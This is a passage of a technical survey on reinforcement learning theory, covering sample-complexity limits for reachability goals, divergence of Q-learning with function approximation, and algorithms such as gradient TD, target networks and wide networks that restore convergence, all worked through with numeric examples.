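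These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every finite environment, but learning may still succeed in a particular one. Alur and colleagues suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

### Knowledge that makes learning possible

The most direct remedy is to set a deadline for reaching the goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a bounded number of samples is enough for a PAC guarantee whenever, for every ε > 0, there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted arrival at γ = 0.99 satisfies this condition, with H = 459 for ε = 0.01. Undiscounted reachability does not, because a run may arrive at step H + 1 and change its score from 0 to 1. The condition also covers several discounted encodings of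 LTL goals with fixed discount factors, but these encodings may rank policies differently from the original goals.

Another remedy is a known lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p, the chance that a learner tries an action n times without seeing a given possible transition is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶, 4.6 million trials reduce this chance to 1%. Voloshin and colleagues combine such a bound with a generative model to learn LTL goals. They point out that without the bound, no amount of data from the generative model can verify an LTL formula.

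A time scale can serve the same purpose. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time T, which resembles a mixing time, the number of steps until a system settles into its long-run behaviour. Under a fixed policy, every run of a finite MDP eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. For any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, T steps are enough for the run to visit every state in such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε.

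Given T, the algorithm of Perez and colleagues treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to success, which makes the agent explore it. The algorithm stops when its current policy is unlikely to encounter any such action within T steps, and returns a policy that, with high probability, is within 6ε of the optimum. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T and the size of the MDP. Perez and colleagues also derive an upper bound on T from the smallest transition probability, but this bound can be very large. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps.

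*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) requires only a bound B on the average time before a run enters its final group of states, under the worst policy and starting state. With a generative model, reachability then takes about B/ε² samples per state-action pair, and no algorithm can do much better. For B = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 million samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A known B excludes the kind of environment used in the impossibility proofs. A policy that repeats an action with a one-in-a-million crash risk takes a million steps on average to crash, so B would have to be at least a million. If B is 1,000, rare crashes may still exist, but transitions with a one-in-a-million risk add at most about 0.001 to the probability of a crash.

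The same rate holds if the agent must maximise the chance of reaching the goal while keeping the probability of avoiding the unsafe set above a threshold. The best policy for this problem may need to use more than the current state to choose actions. Suppose that the agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the goal or the unsafe set with equal probability, and that it must stay safe with a probability of at least 0.9. A policy that gambles with any fixed positive probability at each step will eventually gamble, so its probability of staying safe is 0.5. The optimal policy chooses once, at the start, between staying forever, with probability 0.8, and gambling, with probability 0.2.

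*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) covers environments in which an opponent controls some of the moves. It assumes a bound L on the expected number of steps to the goal in runs that reach it. It then adds a deadline of 2(L + 1)/ε steps to a task that had no time limit, which lowers the probability of success by at most ε/2. For L = 100 and ε = 0.01, the deadline is 20,200 steps. The bound on the number of samples is polynomial, but it grows with 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies it by more than 1,000.

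### An algorithm that becomes optimal without this knowledge

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, replace the missing knowledge with guesses that they keep revising. Their algorithm works in stages k = 1, 2, 3, … and does the following in each:

1. It sets three numbers to 1/2^k: the guess p_k for the smallest transition probability, the allowed error ε_k and the allowed probability of failure δ_k.
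2. It simulates a number of runs, mostly with the best actions from the previous stage and sometimes with random ones. A run ends at the goal or when the agent appears to be stuck in a loop. To decide that a loop has no exit, the algorithm must have tried each action in it often enough to have almost certainly seen any exit with probability p_k or more.
3. It merges each group of states in which the agent can circulate forever into a single state. The option of staying there gets the value 1 if the group contains a goal state and 0 otherwise, which removes the ambiguity in equations such as V = max(V, 0.5).
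4. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal from cautious estimates of the transition probabilities, and extracts a policy.

From some stage on, p_k is below the true smallest probability, and each policy is within ε_k of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ_k. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once ε_k is smaller than this gap, a policy within ε_k of the optimum is exactly optimal. The failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm outputs only optimal policies. This is stronger than the 2024 result for LTL, which shows only that the values approach the optimum.

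In the worst case, the number of runs needed is too large to carry out in practice. For an MDP with four states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the proven lower bound on the gap is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, and ε_k falls below it at stage 78. If the agent explores at random half the time, the formula for the number of runs at that stage gives more than 10⁹⁶.

Palasamudram and colleagues adjusted the algorithm for practical use and tested it on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials on each. The policy's success probability typically settled at stage 2. But on one benchmark, a model of processes competing for shared resources, the lower and upper bounds began to close only around stage 16, so anyone who stopped at stage 2 would have had an optimal policy without knowing it. Even close bounds can be trusted only if p_k is already below the true smallest probability, and the algorithm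 never determines whether it is.

### Finite state spaces

All of these theorems assume finitely many states and actions. The impossibility results still hold in continuous spaces if the dynamics can be arbitrary, because a continuous environment can behave like a finite one. For example, an interval can be divided into a few pieces, with all points in a piece behaving alike.

The positive results do not carry over to continuous environments. Their sample counts grow with the number of states, and some of their assumptions no longer make sense. In the line example, the next position hits any particular point with probability 0, so there is no smallest positive transition probability. The ε-recurrence time requires a run to visit the same position twice, which will almost never happen. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms for temporal goals have worked well in some continuous environments,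 and see this as a gap between theory and practice.

A different kind of knowledge, such as the bound of 0.05 on the noise in the line example, can replace these assumptions. The bound rules out a rare large push that carries the point into the unsafe set, which no finite record of past steps could do.

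## Where the convergence proof breaks with neural networks

Deep Q-learning uses the same target as the table version, r + γ · max_a' Q(s', a'), but it changes the weights of a network instead of a single cell. If θ stands for the weights, the usual update is

θ ← θ + α · [target − Q_θ(s, a)] · ∇Q_θ(s, a)

The gradient ∇Q_θ(s, a) lists how fast the estimate for (s, a) changes with each weight, so the update moves this estimate towards the target. A table is the special case in which every cell is its own weight. There the gradient is 1 for the cell in question and 0 for all others. In a network, most weights affect the estimates in many states at once, and the steps of the tabular proof fail one after another:

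| Step in the tabular proof | What happens with a network |
|---|---|
| An update changes one cell and no other | An update also shifts estimates elsewhere, possibly including the one inside the target |
| A new value is an average of the old value and the target, so all values stay within a fixed range | Estimates that shift as a side effect can leave that range |
| The agent's behaviour affects how often a cell changes, but not the value it approaches | Behaviour determines which states count most when the weights cannot fit all of them, and so affects the result |
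| Each application of the Bellman operator shrinks the largest error by the factor γ | The network can represent only some functions, and moving to the nearest of these can enlarge the error again |
| The agent updates every cell infinitely often | In a continuous space the agent hardly ever returns to the same state |

The Bellman operator is still a contraction in the maximum norm, even for continuous states. The proof fails because the algorithm's updates no longer correspond to applying that operator.

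### A two-state example

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The approximator has one weight, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w. Both estimates are exactly right when w = 0.

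An update at state 1 has the target γ · 2w, the current estimate w and the gradient 1:

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] · w

For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the factor is 1.098, and 100 such updates multiply w by more than 11,000. This happens because each update also raises its own target. If w starts at 1, the first update raises the estimate from 1 to 1.098 but the target from 1.98 to 2.17, so the gap between them widens. With separate cells, the target would stay at 1.98 and the gap would narrow.

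Updates at state 2 pull the other way. The target there is 2γw, the estimate is 2w and the gradient is 2, so

w ← [1 − 4α(1 − γ)] · w

With the same numbers, each update at state 2 multiplies w by 0.996, so it takes 24 of them to undo one update at state 1. If the agent samples both states equally often, each update changes w by α(6γ − 5)/2 · w on average, so w grows whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, w grows even if only about 4% of the updates are at state 1.

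Sampling the states as the chain visits them solves the problem. A run of 100 steps that starts in state 1 updates w once at state 1 and 99 times at state 2. Together, these updates multiply w by 1.098 × 0.996⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74, so w approaches 0 over repeated runs.

Whether the estimates diverge also depends on details of the approximator. Van Hasselt and colleagues add a second weight, u, so that the estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). With equal sampling, the estimates first grow as before but then converge to 0.

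### The Bellman operator followed by a projection

The same failure appears if the agent does whole rounds of exact computation. In each round it applies the Bellman operator to both estimates and then picks the w that fits the results best. This second step is a projection: it replaces a function with the closest one that the approximator can represent, where "closest" means the smallest squared error, weighted by how often each state occurs in the data. With equal weights, γ = 0.99 and w = 1 at the start, one round gives:

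| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error | Euclidean distance from the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimates | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| After the Bellman operator | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.80 |
| After the projection | 1.19 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.66 |

The operator reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.98. But the approximator cannot represent two equal non-zero values, because its estimate for state 2 is always twice its estimate for state 1. The best fit therefore raises the largest error to 2.38. Each round multiplies w by 1.188, so after ten rounds w is 5.6 times its original size.

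The Bellman operator never increases the largest error, and the projection never increases the Euclidean distance from the true values if the approximator can represent them. Because these two measures differ, the operator can increase the Euclidean distance by more than the projection reduces it. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) traces the difficulty to this mismatch. Convergence is guaranteed if the operator is a contraction and the projection never increases distances, both in the same norm. Whether this condition holds depends on how the agent samples states.

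A neural network makes the projection less well defined. The functions it can represent form a curved set, so several of them may be equally close to a given target, and training may stop at a local minimum that is not the closest function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that one round of fitting then no longer defines a single next estimate, so an argument based on repeating one fixed operation does not apply.

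### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". The two-state example has all three, and removing any one of them makes it converge:

- With a table instead of the shared weight, the estimate for state 2 shrinks at each of its updates and the estimate for state 1 follows it.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the return that the agent actually observed, which is 0. An update at state 1 then multiplies w by 0.9.
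- With on-policy data, meaning states sampled as the policy visits them, the many updates at state 2 outweigh the few at state 1.

An agent can also bootstrap less by adding up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate, which replaces γ with γⁿ in the formulas above. With equal sampling and γ = 0.99, the example converges when n is at least 19, because γⁿ is then below 5/6.

Supervised learning does not have this problem because it minimises a fixed error, which small enough gradient steps reduce. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the root cause of divergence is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective. The update treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the weights being updated. Differentiating the target too would give the true gradient of the squared Bellman error. However, *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear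 TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) explains that each update would then need two independent samples of the next state, and a real environment supplies only one.

Leemon Baird published a related example in 1995. In the version now common in textbooks, the policy under study always moves to the seventh of seven states, and all rewards are 0. The value estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. The agent updates all states equally often, although the policy would spend nearly all its time in the seventh. Updates to the other six states keep increasing the shared weight w₈, and the weights diverge at γ = 0.99.

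Baird's approximator has eight weights for seven states and can represent every value function, so the projection changes nothing. An agent that fitted its targets exactly in every round would converge, as it would with a table. Training diverges only with the usual small steps, because each step changes the estimates of several states at once. A network large enough to fit any target can therefore still diverge.

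Temporal-difference estimates can diverge even when off-policy data is close to on-policy data. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a conference paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, reports a converse to the convergence result. For any long-run distribution and any sampling distribution that differs from it, there is a Markov chain with that long-run distribution, and a linear approximator, for which the estimates diverge.

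### What survives for linear approximators

The positive result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy concerns temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value function of one fixed policy. Its target is r + γV(s'), without a maximum over actions. The approximator must be linear, meaning the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, called features. The features can be nonlinear, such as x², but learning changes only their weights.

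The proof works because there is a norm in which both steps behave well. Let μ(s) be the long-run share of time that the policy spends in state s, and measure a function V by the sum of μ(s) · V(s)² over all states. The projection never increases this quantity when the data come from μ. Neither does averaging over next states:

Σ_s μ(s) · (E[V(s') | s])² ≤ Σ_s μ(s) · E[V(s')² | s] = Σ_s' μ(s') · V(s')²

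The inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The equality holds because μ is the long-run distribution: if s follows it, so does s'. The discount factor then makes the combined operation a contraction. The equality fails with any other sampling distribution, and this failure causes the growth at state 1 in the two-state example.

The theorem states that TD learning converges with probability 1 if the features are linearly independent, the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent learns from one endless run of the policy. It also covers infinite state spaces under technical conditions, so continuous states alone do not rule out convergence. The limit is generally not the best fit to the true values. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the target relies on observed rewards instead of estimates. The error of the limit is at most

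(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the error of the best fit. For γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 at λ = 0, where the agent bootstraps after every step, 10.9 at λ = 0.9, and 1 at λ = 1, where it does not bootstrap.

Weighting by μ, like any average over visited states, leaves out errors at states that are not visited. In the line example, |x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.05, so in the long run the point stays within 0.1 of zero. The bound would therefore still hold if the estimated value at x = 0.8, a permitted start, were completely wrong.

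The proof also needs a fixed policy. In Q-learning, the maximum in the target may select an action that rarely appears in the data. A norm that averages over the data then does little to bound the error in that action's estimated value.

### A nonlinear approximator that diverges on-policy

For nonlinear approximators, even TD learning with a fixed policy and on-policy data can diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an example with three states arranged in a ring. At each step, the system stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves on to the next state, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. All rewards are 0, so the true values are 0. Apart from the labelling of the states and an overall scale, the approximator is

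V_θ(s) = e^(εθ) · cos(√3/2 · θ + 2πs/3)

with a single weight θ and a small constant ε > 0. The three estimates form a point in three-dimensional space. As θ grows, this point circles the true values on an outward spiral. With ε = 0.05, each full turn makes the estimates 1.44 times larger. The estimates approach the true values only as θ goes to minus infinity.

For γ = 0.99, the Bellman targets are about half as far from the true values as the estimates are, and turned forwards by 60°. An unconstrained learner would move inwards and forwards, but the approximator can only move along its curve, which goes slightly outwards as it goes forwards. At θ = 0, for instance, the estimates are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the targets are −0.495, 0.248 and 0.248. Averaged over the three states, which the chain visits equally often, the update raises θ by 0.167α. The average update is positive at every other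 θ too, and it grows with the estimates, so they never stop spiralling outwards.

Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that the chain's one-way circulation is essential to the divergence. A chain is reversible if a long-run recording of it would be statistically the same played backwards. For reversible chains, TD learning follows the gradient of a fixed error, and on average it moves towards a local minimum for any smooth approximator. When Brandfonbrener and Bruna added enough backward transitions to the ring, the spiral converged. With the formula and numbers above, and the probability of staying put still at 1/2, this happens once the backward probability exceeds about 0.22. Three-step targets also made the spiral converge. They also proved that whenever a chain circulates strongly enough to give the average updates a rotating component, some approximator diverges on it.

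These approximators are artificial, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy presented their example as a warning, not as a reason to rule out nonlinear approximators. They left open whether ordinary neural networks could diverge this way. Brandfonbrener and Bruna give a partial answer for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. These include networks without bias terms that use the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimates of such a network cannot spiral outward forever, because they must keep returning to a bounded region. However, the proof treats the updates as a smooth, noise-free flow, and the bound is loose. If rewards have a typical size of 1 and γ = 0.99, the region extends to estimates of size 100, which is no better than a guarantee for a network that always outputs zero.

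Their stronger theorem proves convergence to the true values if the chain is reversible enough relative to how unevenly the network responds to updates in different directions. But the theorem also requires the network to have at least as many weights as there are states, which is impossible for a finite network in a continuous state space.

### When the policy jumps

So far the policy has been fixed. A learning agent also changes its policy, usually to the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest estimate. When two actions have nearly equal estimates, a tiny change in either can switch the agent to a completely different action. With a table, this switch only changes how often the agent updates each cell. With shared weights, it also changes which states the approximator has to fit, and the new fit may change the policy again.

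Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, isolate this problem with a very small task. From the start, the agent can go left through states B and D or right through states C and E. Going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. The approximator has one shared estimate for B and E, and another for C and D. The agent evaluates its current policy exactly on the states that the policy visits, then compares the estimates for B and C and picks the higher one. Moving the rewards along the two paths gives three outcomes:

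| True values of B, D, C, E | After evaluating "left" | After evaluating "right" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | B = 0, C = 1: go right | B = 3, C = 2: go left | Switches forever |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | B = 0, C = −1: go left | B = −1, C = 2: go right | Keeps whichever policy came first |
| 0, −1, 2, 3 | B = 0, C = −1: go left | B = 3, C = 2: go left | Always ends with the worse policy |

In the last row, an agent that goes right correctly learns that E is worth 3. But B shares this estimate, so going left now looks better. Once the agent goes left, it learns that D is worth −1. This estimate makes C look bad, so the agent never goes right again.

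This calculation has no noise, the data are on-policy, and the agent does not bootstrap. Its estimates are exact in every state it visits after the start. The failure therefore differs from the deadly triad, and preventing the weights from growing would not fix it.

Young and Sutton credit Geoffrey Gordon with first observing such oscillation, in 1996. Gordon studied Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action that the agent actually takes next. In 2000, Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed that approximate value iteration, which alternates between the Bellman operator and a projection, may have no fixed point. In such cases the weights may still stay bounded. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights of one-step Sarsa with a linear approximator end up in a bounded region. A similar result holds for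 V(0), the algorithm behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon. But a bounded region can contain both good and bad policies, and the proof gives little information about which of them the agent will use.

Young and Sutton also trained small neural networks on versions of the three tasks, with 30 runs each. Networks with four hidden units learned good policies on all of them, though slowly on the task from the last row. Networks with two hidden units, too few to fit both paths, kept switching policies on the first task. On the last task, they usually settled on the worse policy, but in 7 of the 30 runs they switched back and forth. On the middle task, all runs eventually found the better policy, although many first approached the worse one. Young and Sutton could not tell whether this was a general strength of deep Q-learning or an accident of their setup.

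### Good features can still require too many samples

An algorithm that avoids both divergence and oscillation could still need an impractical amount of data. Suppose the optimal Q-function is exactly linear in d known features, so the agent only has to learn d weights. In ordinary regression, a number of samples roughly proportional to d would be enough. In 2021, Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved that for planning in an MDP, the number can grow exponentially with d, even if a simulator returns a sample for any state and action the agent asks for. Their proof uses the fact that a d-dimensional space can contain exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. In their environments, one good action is hidden among that many candidates, and trying one candidate reveals almost nothing about the others. The best action is also only slightly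 better than the next best. Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade then proved an exponential bound for agents that have to explore by acting, even when the best action is better by a constant margin. With a simulator, such a margin makes efficient learning possible. These worst-case bounds show that a guarantee needs assumptions beyond good features.

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

A counterexample proves that divergence can happen, but doesn't show how often it does. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured this for deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of deep Q-learning that had learned to play many Atari games. DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, including off-policy learning, because it learns from stored transitions that earlier versions of its policy produced. The researchers trained 336 variants on 57 games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. Rewards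 were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called any estimate beyond that bound "soft divergence".

No run diverged without limit, in the sense of producing numbers too large for the computer to store. Soft divergence, however, was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with the plain Q-learning target, and estimates often climbed past a million before falling back below 100. This resembles the two-state example with the additional weight u. The rates changed with each part of the triad:

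- Plain Q-learning that bootstrapped after one step exceeded the limit in 94% of runs, compared with 21% when it bootstrapped after ten.
- Replaying transitions with large errors more often makes the data more off-policy. The strongest setting raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for the more stable double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation and computes its targets with an older copy of the network.
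- Larger networks were less stable with plain Q-learning, at 67% compared with 53% for small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a larger network can behave more like a table.

The absence of unlimited divergence is weaker evidence than it seems. The runs used the optimiser Adam with a step size of 0.0001. Adam rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the step size, however large the error is. The weights can therefore grow only roughly linearly with the number of updates, whereas w in the two-state example grows exponentially. The limit of 100 is also far above the achievable values in most games, so estimates below it can still be badly wrong.

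Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, but some had estimates of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the ranking of the actions was roughly right. The larger networks achieved the best scores despite being less stable. The best single configuration used plain Q-learning with a large network and ten-step targets.

These measurements date from 2018 and cover one family of algorithms on short runs. Brandfonbrener and Bruna cite 2019 experiments by Justin Fu and colleagues that also found divergence to be rare, but less likely with more expressive networks. The effect of network size therefore seems to depend on the setup. Learning from a fixed log of data may be riskier because the agent cannot try an action it overestimates and observe the result, as an Atari agent soon would. Kang points to work from 2021 that found the same instability as in the two-state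 example in neural networks trained on logged data, even with some pre-training of the features.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that RL algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. An engineer can at least look for exploding estimates. In Young and Sutton's worst case, the agent follows the worse policy, but its estimates of the returns after its first move are exact, so checking them against the observed returns would not reveal the problem.

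## Algorithms that restore convergence, and what they guarantee

Researchers have responded to the divergence examples with modified algorithms and with proofs for restricted settings. The limit an algorithm reaches matters as much as convergence itself, because several of these methods converge to something other than the true values.

### Following a true gradient

In 1995 Baird proposed residual-gradient methods, which minimise the average squared Bellman error, where the Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and its expected target. They differentiate the target as well as the estimate, so they perform gradient descent on a fixed function. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, a residual-gradient update at state 1 multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 · 0.98² = 0.904 instead of 1.098, so w shrinks.

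With only one sample of the next state per update, the method minimises a different error, which includes the randomness of the environment. In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, state A leads to B or C with equal probability. B then gives a reward of 1, C gives 0, and the episode ends. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. The one-sample method settles at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, even when a table stores a separate value for each state, because moving the values of B and C towards that of A reduces the error on the transition out of A.

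Gradient-TD methods need only one sample. They minimise the projected Bellman error, which is the part of the Bellman error that the approximator could remove. For linear features φ(s) and the error δ = r + γV(s') − V(s), one version keeps a second set of weights h:

θ ← θ + α · (φ(s) − γφ(s')) · (φ(s) · h)

h ← h + β · (δ − φ(s) · h) · φ(s)

The weights h learn to predict δ from the features. If h learns fast enough in the two-state example with equal sampling, it stays near 0.188w. The average change in w is then −0.088αw, compared with +0.47αw for ordinary TD learning.

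With linear features and suitable step sizes, gradient TD converges even on off-policy data. It reaches the solution that ordinary TD would reach if it converged, but on off-policy data this solution can be far from the true values. For networks, *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a nonlinear version from 2009 is guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum. The paper adds that the extra variable makes training less stable in practice, so deep RL seldom uses these methods.

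### Freezing the target

A target network is an older copy of the network being trained, and it supplies the next state's value in the target. It stays fixed for m updates, and then the algorithm overwrites it with the current weights. Between overwrites, learning is ordinary regression towards fixed targets. If m is very large, each period amounts to one step of projected value iteration, which applies the Bellman operator and then a projection.

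Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, works out when this helps in a finite MDP with linear features and a constant step size. If there is only one weight and one policy, his formula for a whole period is

new error = [p + (1 − αg)^m · (1 − p)] · old error

Here g is the average squared feature, and p is the factor by which projected value iteration multiplies the error. The period m = 1 gives ordinary linear Q-learning. The error shrinks if the expression in brackets lies between −1 and 1. Three cases show how differently the period can act:

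| Case | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | Very large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example, α = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Features 1 and −10 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.44 | −1.96 | −4.03 |
| p = −0.5 and αg = 1.8 | −1.70 | 0.46 | −1.27 | 0.11 | −0.50 |

The two-state example does not converge with any target network update period. The middle row extends an example from Lee and Lim (2026), *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, in which ordinary linear Q-learning reaches the solution in one step but projected value iteration diverges. A target network makes this case worse. In the last row, the steps are too large for ordinary Q-learning to converge, but a target network with a period of 2, or of 4 or more, restores convergence.

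With several actions, the maximum in the target can switch between policies, and each policy has its own matrix in place of p. Lee therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth rate any sequence of these matrices can produce. If this radius is below 1 for projected value iteration and the step size is small enough, every sufficiently long period leads to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation. If it is below 1 for ordinary linear Q-learning, the period m = 1 also leads to that solution. Intermediate periods can fail even if both conditions hold. A radius above 1 does not prove divergence, since the worst sequence may never occur. Lee proves the convergence results for updates without sampling noise and outlines how to include it.

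Soft updates move the target a little at every step:

target weights ← (1 − β) · target weights + β · current weights

A small enough β > 0 works under the same condition as a long period. If the algorithm moves the target after updating the current weights, a β close to 1 works whenever the radius for ordinary linear Q-learning is below 1. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) replaces the single period with a weighted average over all periods, which gives a continuous path between the same two extremes.

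An engineer can rarely check these conditions. Each deterministic policy has its own matrix, so ten states and four actions produce more than a million matrices, and these depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Lee and Lim point out that without such a condition, the projected Bellman equation may have no solution or several.

When values are stored in a table, convergence is not in doubt, but the period affects its speed. Weissmann and colleagues prove that even the best constant period requires more samples by a logarithmic factor. Early in training, the estimates are so far off that a rough application of the Bellman operator still improves them. Later, the error from this approximation becomes the largest. Each period should therefore be γ^(−2/3) times as long as the one before, which for γ = 0.99 doubles the length about every 100 periods. They also trained DQN on LunarLander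 with plain gradient descent. Training sometimes failed completely with short periods, was fast and then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones. Growing periods made training more stable, although the theory does not cover neural networks.

### Penalising large weights

Regularisation pulls the weights towards zero at each update. With a penalty of strength η, the average change in the two-state example becomes α(0.47 − η)w, so w shrinks if η is above 0.47. The same penalty distorts value estimates in other problems. If a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step, its true value is 100 at γ = 0.99. A one-weight estimate settles where 1 + 0.99w − w − ηw = 0, which gives w ≈ 2.1 when η = 0.47.

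Lee describes a 2021 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that combines a target network with regularisation and projects the weights into a bounded region. The algorithm converges for linear Q-learning, but to a regularised solution. A 2023 method truncates the estimates, and its guarantee includes a remaining error from function approximation.

### A bounded set instead of a limit

Linear Q-learning needs none of these modifications to keep its weights bounded if the agent explores suitably. Sean Meyn proved this in 2024, and Liu and colleagues added a rate. For |A| actions, their agent takes action a in state s with probability

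ε/|A| + (1 − ε) · exp(κQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(κQ(s, b))

The second part is a softmax, which favours actions with high estimates. Once the length ‖w‖ of the weight vector exceeds 1, the agent sets κ = κ₀/‖w‖. The policy then depends only on the direction of w, so it changes smoothly even when the weights are large. With a small ε and a large κ₀, it is also nearly greedy. The agent then collects data with almost the same policy that the maximum in the target implies, which is close to the on-policy case where TD updates shrink large weights.

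Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the form

E[‖w_t‖²] ≤ c_t · ‖w₀‖² + B

where c_t goes to zero and B is a constant. B depends on γ, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature vector. The proof requires a finite MDP, a small enough ε, a large enough κ₀, suitably shrinking step sizes and the same condition on random behaviour as their result for tables. The result does not contradict the two-state example, where the equal sampling of both states does not come from running the policy.

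A guarantee that the weights stay bounded is much weaker than a guarantee that they converge. Convergence makes the estimates settle, and the greedy policy settles with them unless two actions tie. Bounded weights can keep changing forever. For example, if an agent goes left when w is positive and right when it is negative, a bound of 1 on E[w²] still allows w to alternate between 0.5 and −0.5, which changes the policy each time. Young and Sutton's agent, which switches forever between a good and a bad policy, also has bounded weights. A bound also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since weights that are all zero satisfy it.

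### Very wide networks

A very wide network can avoid divergence because its weights hardly move during training. Cai and colleagues study a network with m hidden units:

Q(x) = (1/√m) · Σ_r b_r · max(0, W_r · x)

The vector x encodes the state and action and has length 1. Each b_r is a fixed random sign, and training changes only the weight vectors W_r. After each update, the algorithm projects the weights back to within a total distance B of their starting point. Because B limits the combined movement of all m units, a typical unit moves by at most B/√m. For B = 10, that is 0.1 with 10,000 units and 0.01 with a million.

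Each W_r starts with a length of about 1, so such small movements rarely switch a unit on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the output is linear in the weights. The network then behaves like a linear approximator whose features come from the random starting weights, and the convergence argument for linear TD learning applies.

For a fixed policy and on-policy data, Cai and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between the trained network and the TD solution of its linear version. After T updates it is at most

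16(B² + σ²) / ((1 − γ)² · √T) + O(B³/m^(1/2) + B^(5/2)/m^(1/4))

where σ² limits the noise in the updates. The TD solution itself is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as far from the true values as the best function in the same class. Both distances are averages over the states that the policy visits. The result covers continuous states and finitely many actions, provided that the vectors x do not concentrate near any plane through the origin.

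The bound requires enormous networks and a very large number of updates. The estimates cannot move by more than B, so B must be about 100 to learn values of around 100. Ignoring unstated constants, the last term then falls to 1 only at a width of 10²⁰. With γ = 0.99, the first term needs more than 10¹⁸ updates to fall to 1.

For Q-learning, Cai and colleagues add a condition on exploration. For any two weight settings, the mean squared difference between their Q-values on the exploration data must exceed, by a fixed margin, γ² times the mean squared difference between their maxima over actions. Suppose the agent chooses randomly between two actions, and two Q-functions differ by 1 only in the better action. The mean squared differences are then 0.5 and 1, so the condition fails for any γ above 0.71. Cai and colleagues call the condition strong, but knew of no weaker one even for linear Q-learning.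 *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes a 2020 proof by Xu and Gu that deep Q-learning with a wide enough network converges at a rate of 1/√T. According to Liu and colleagues, that proof assumes that the exploring policy is already close to optimal.

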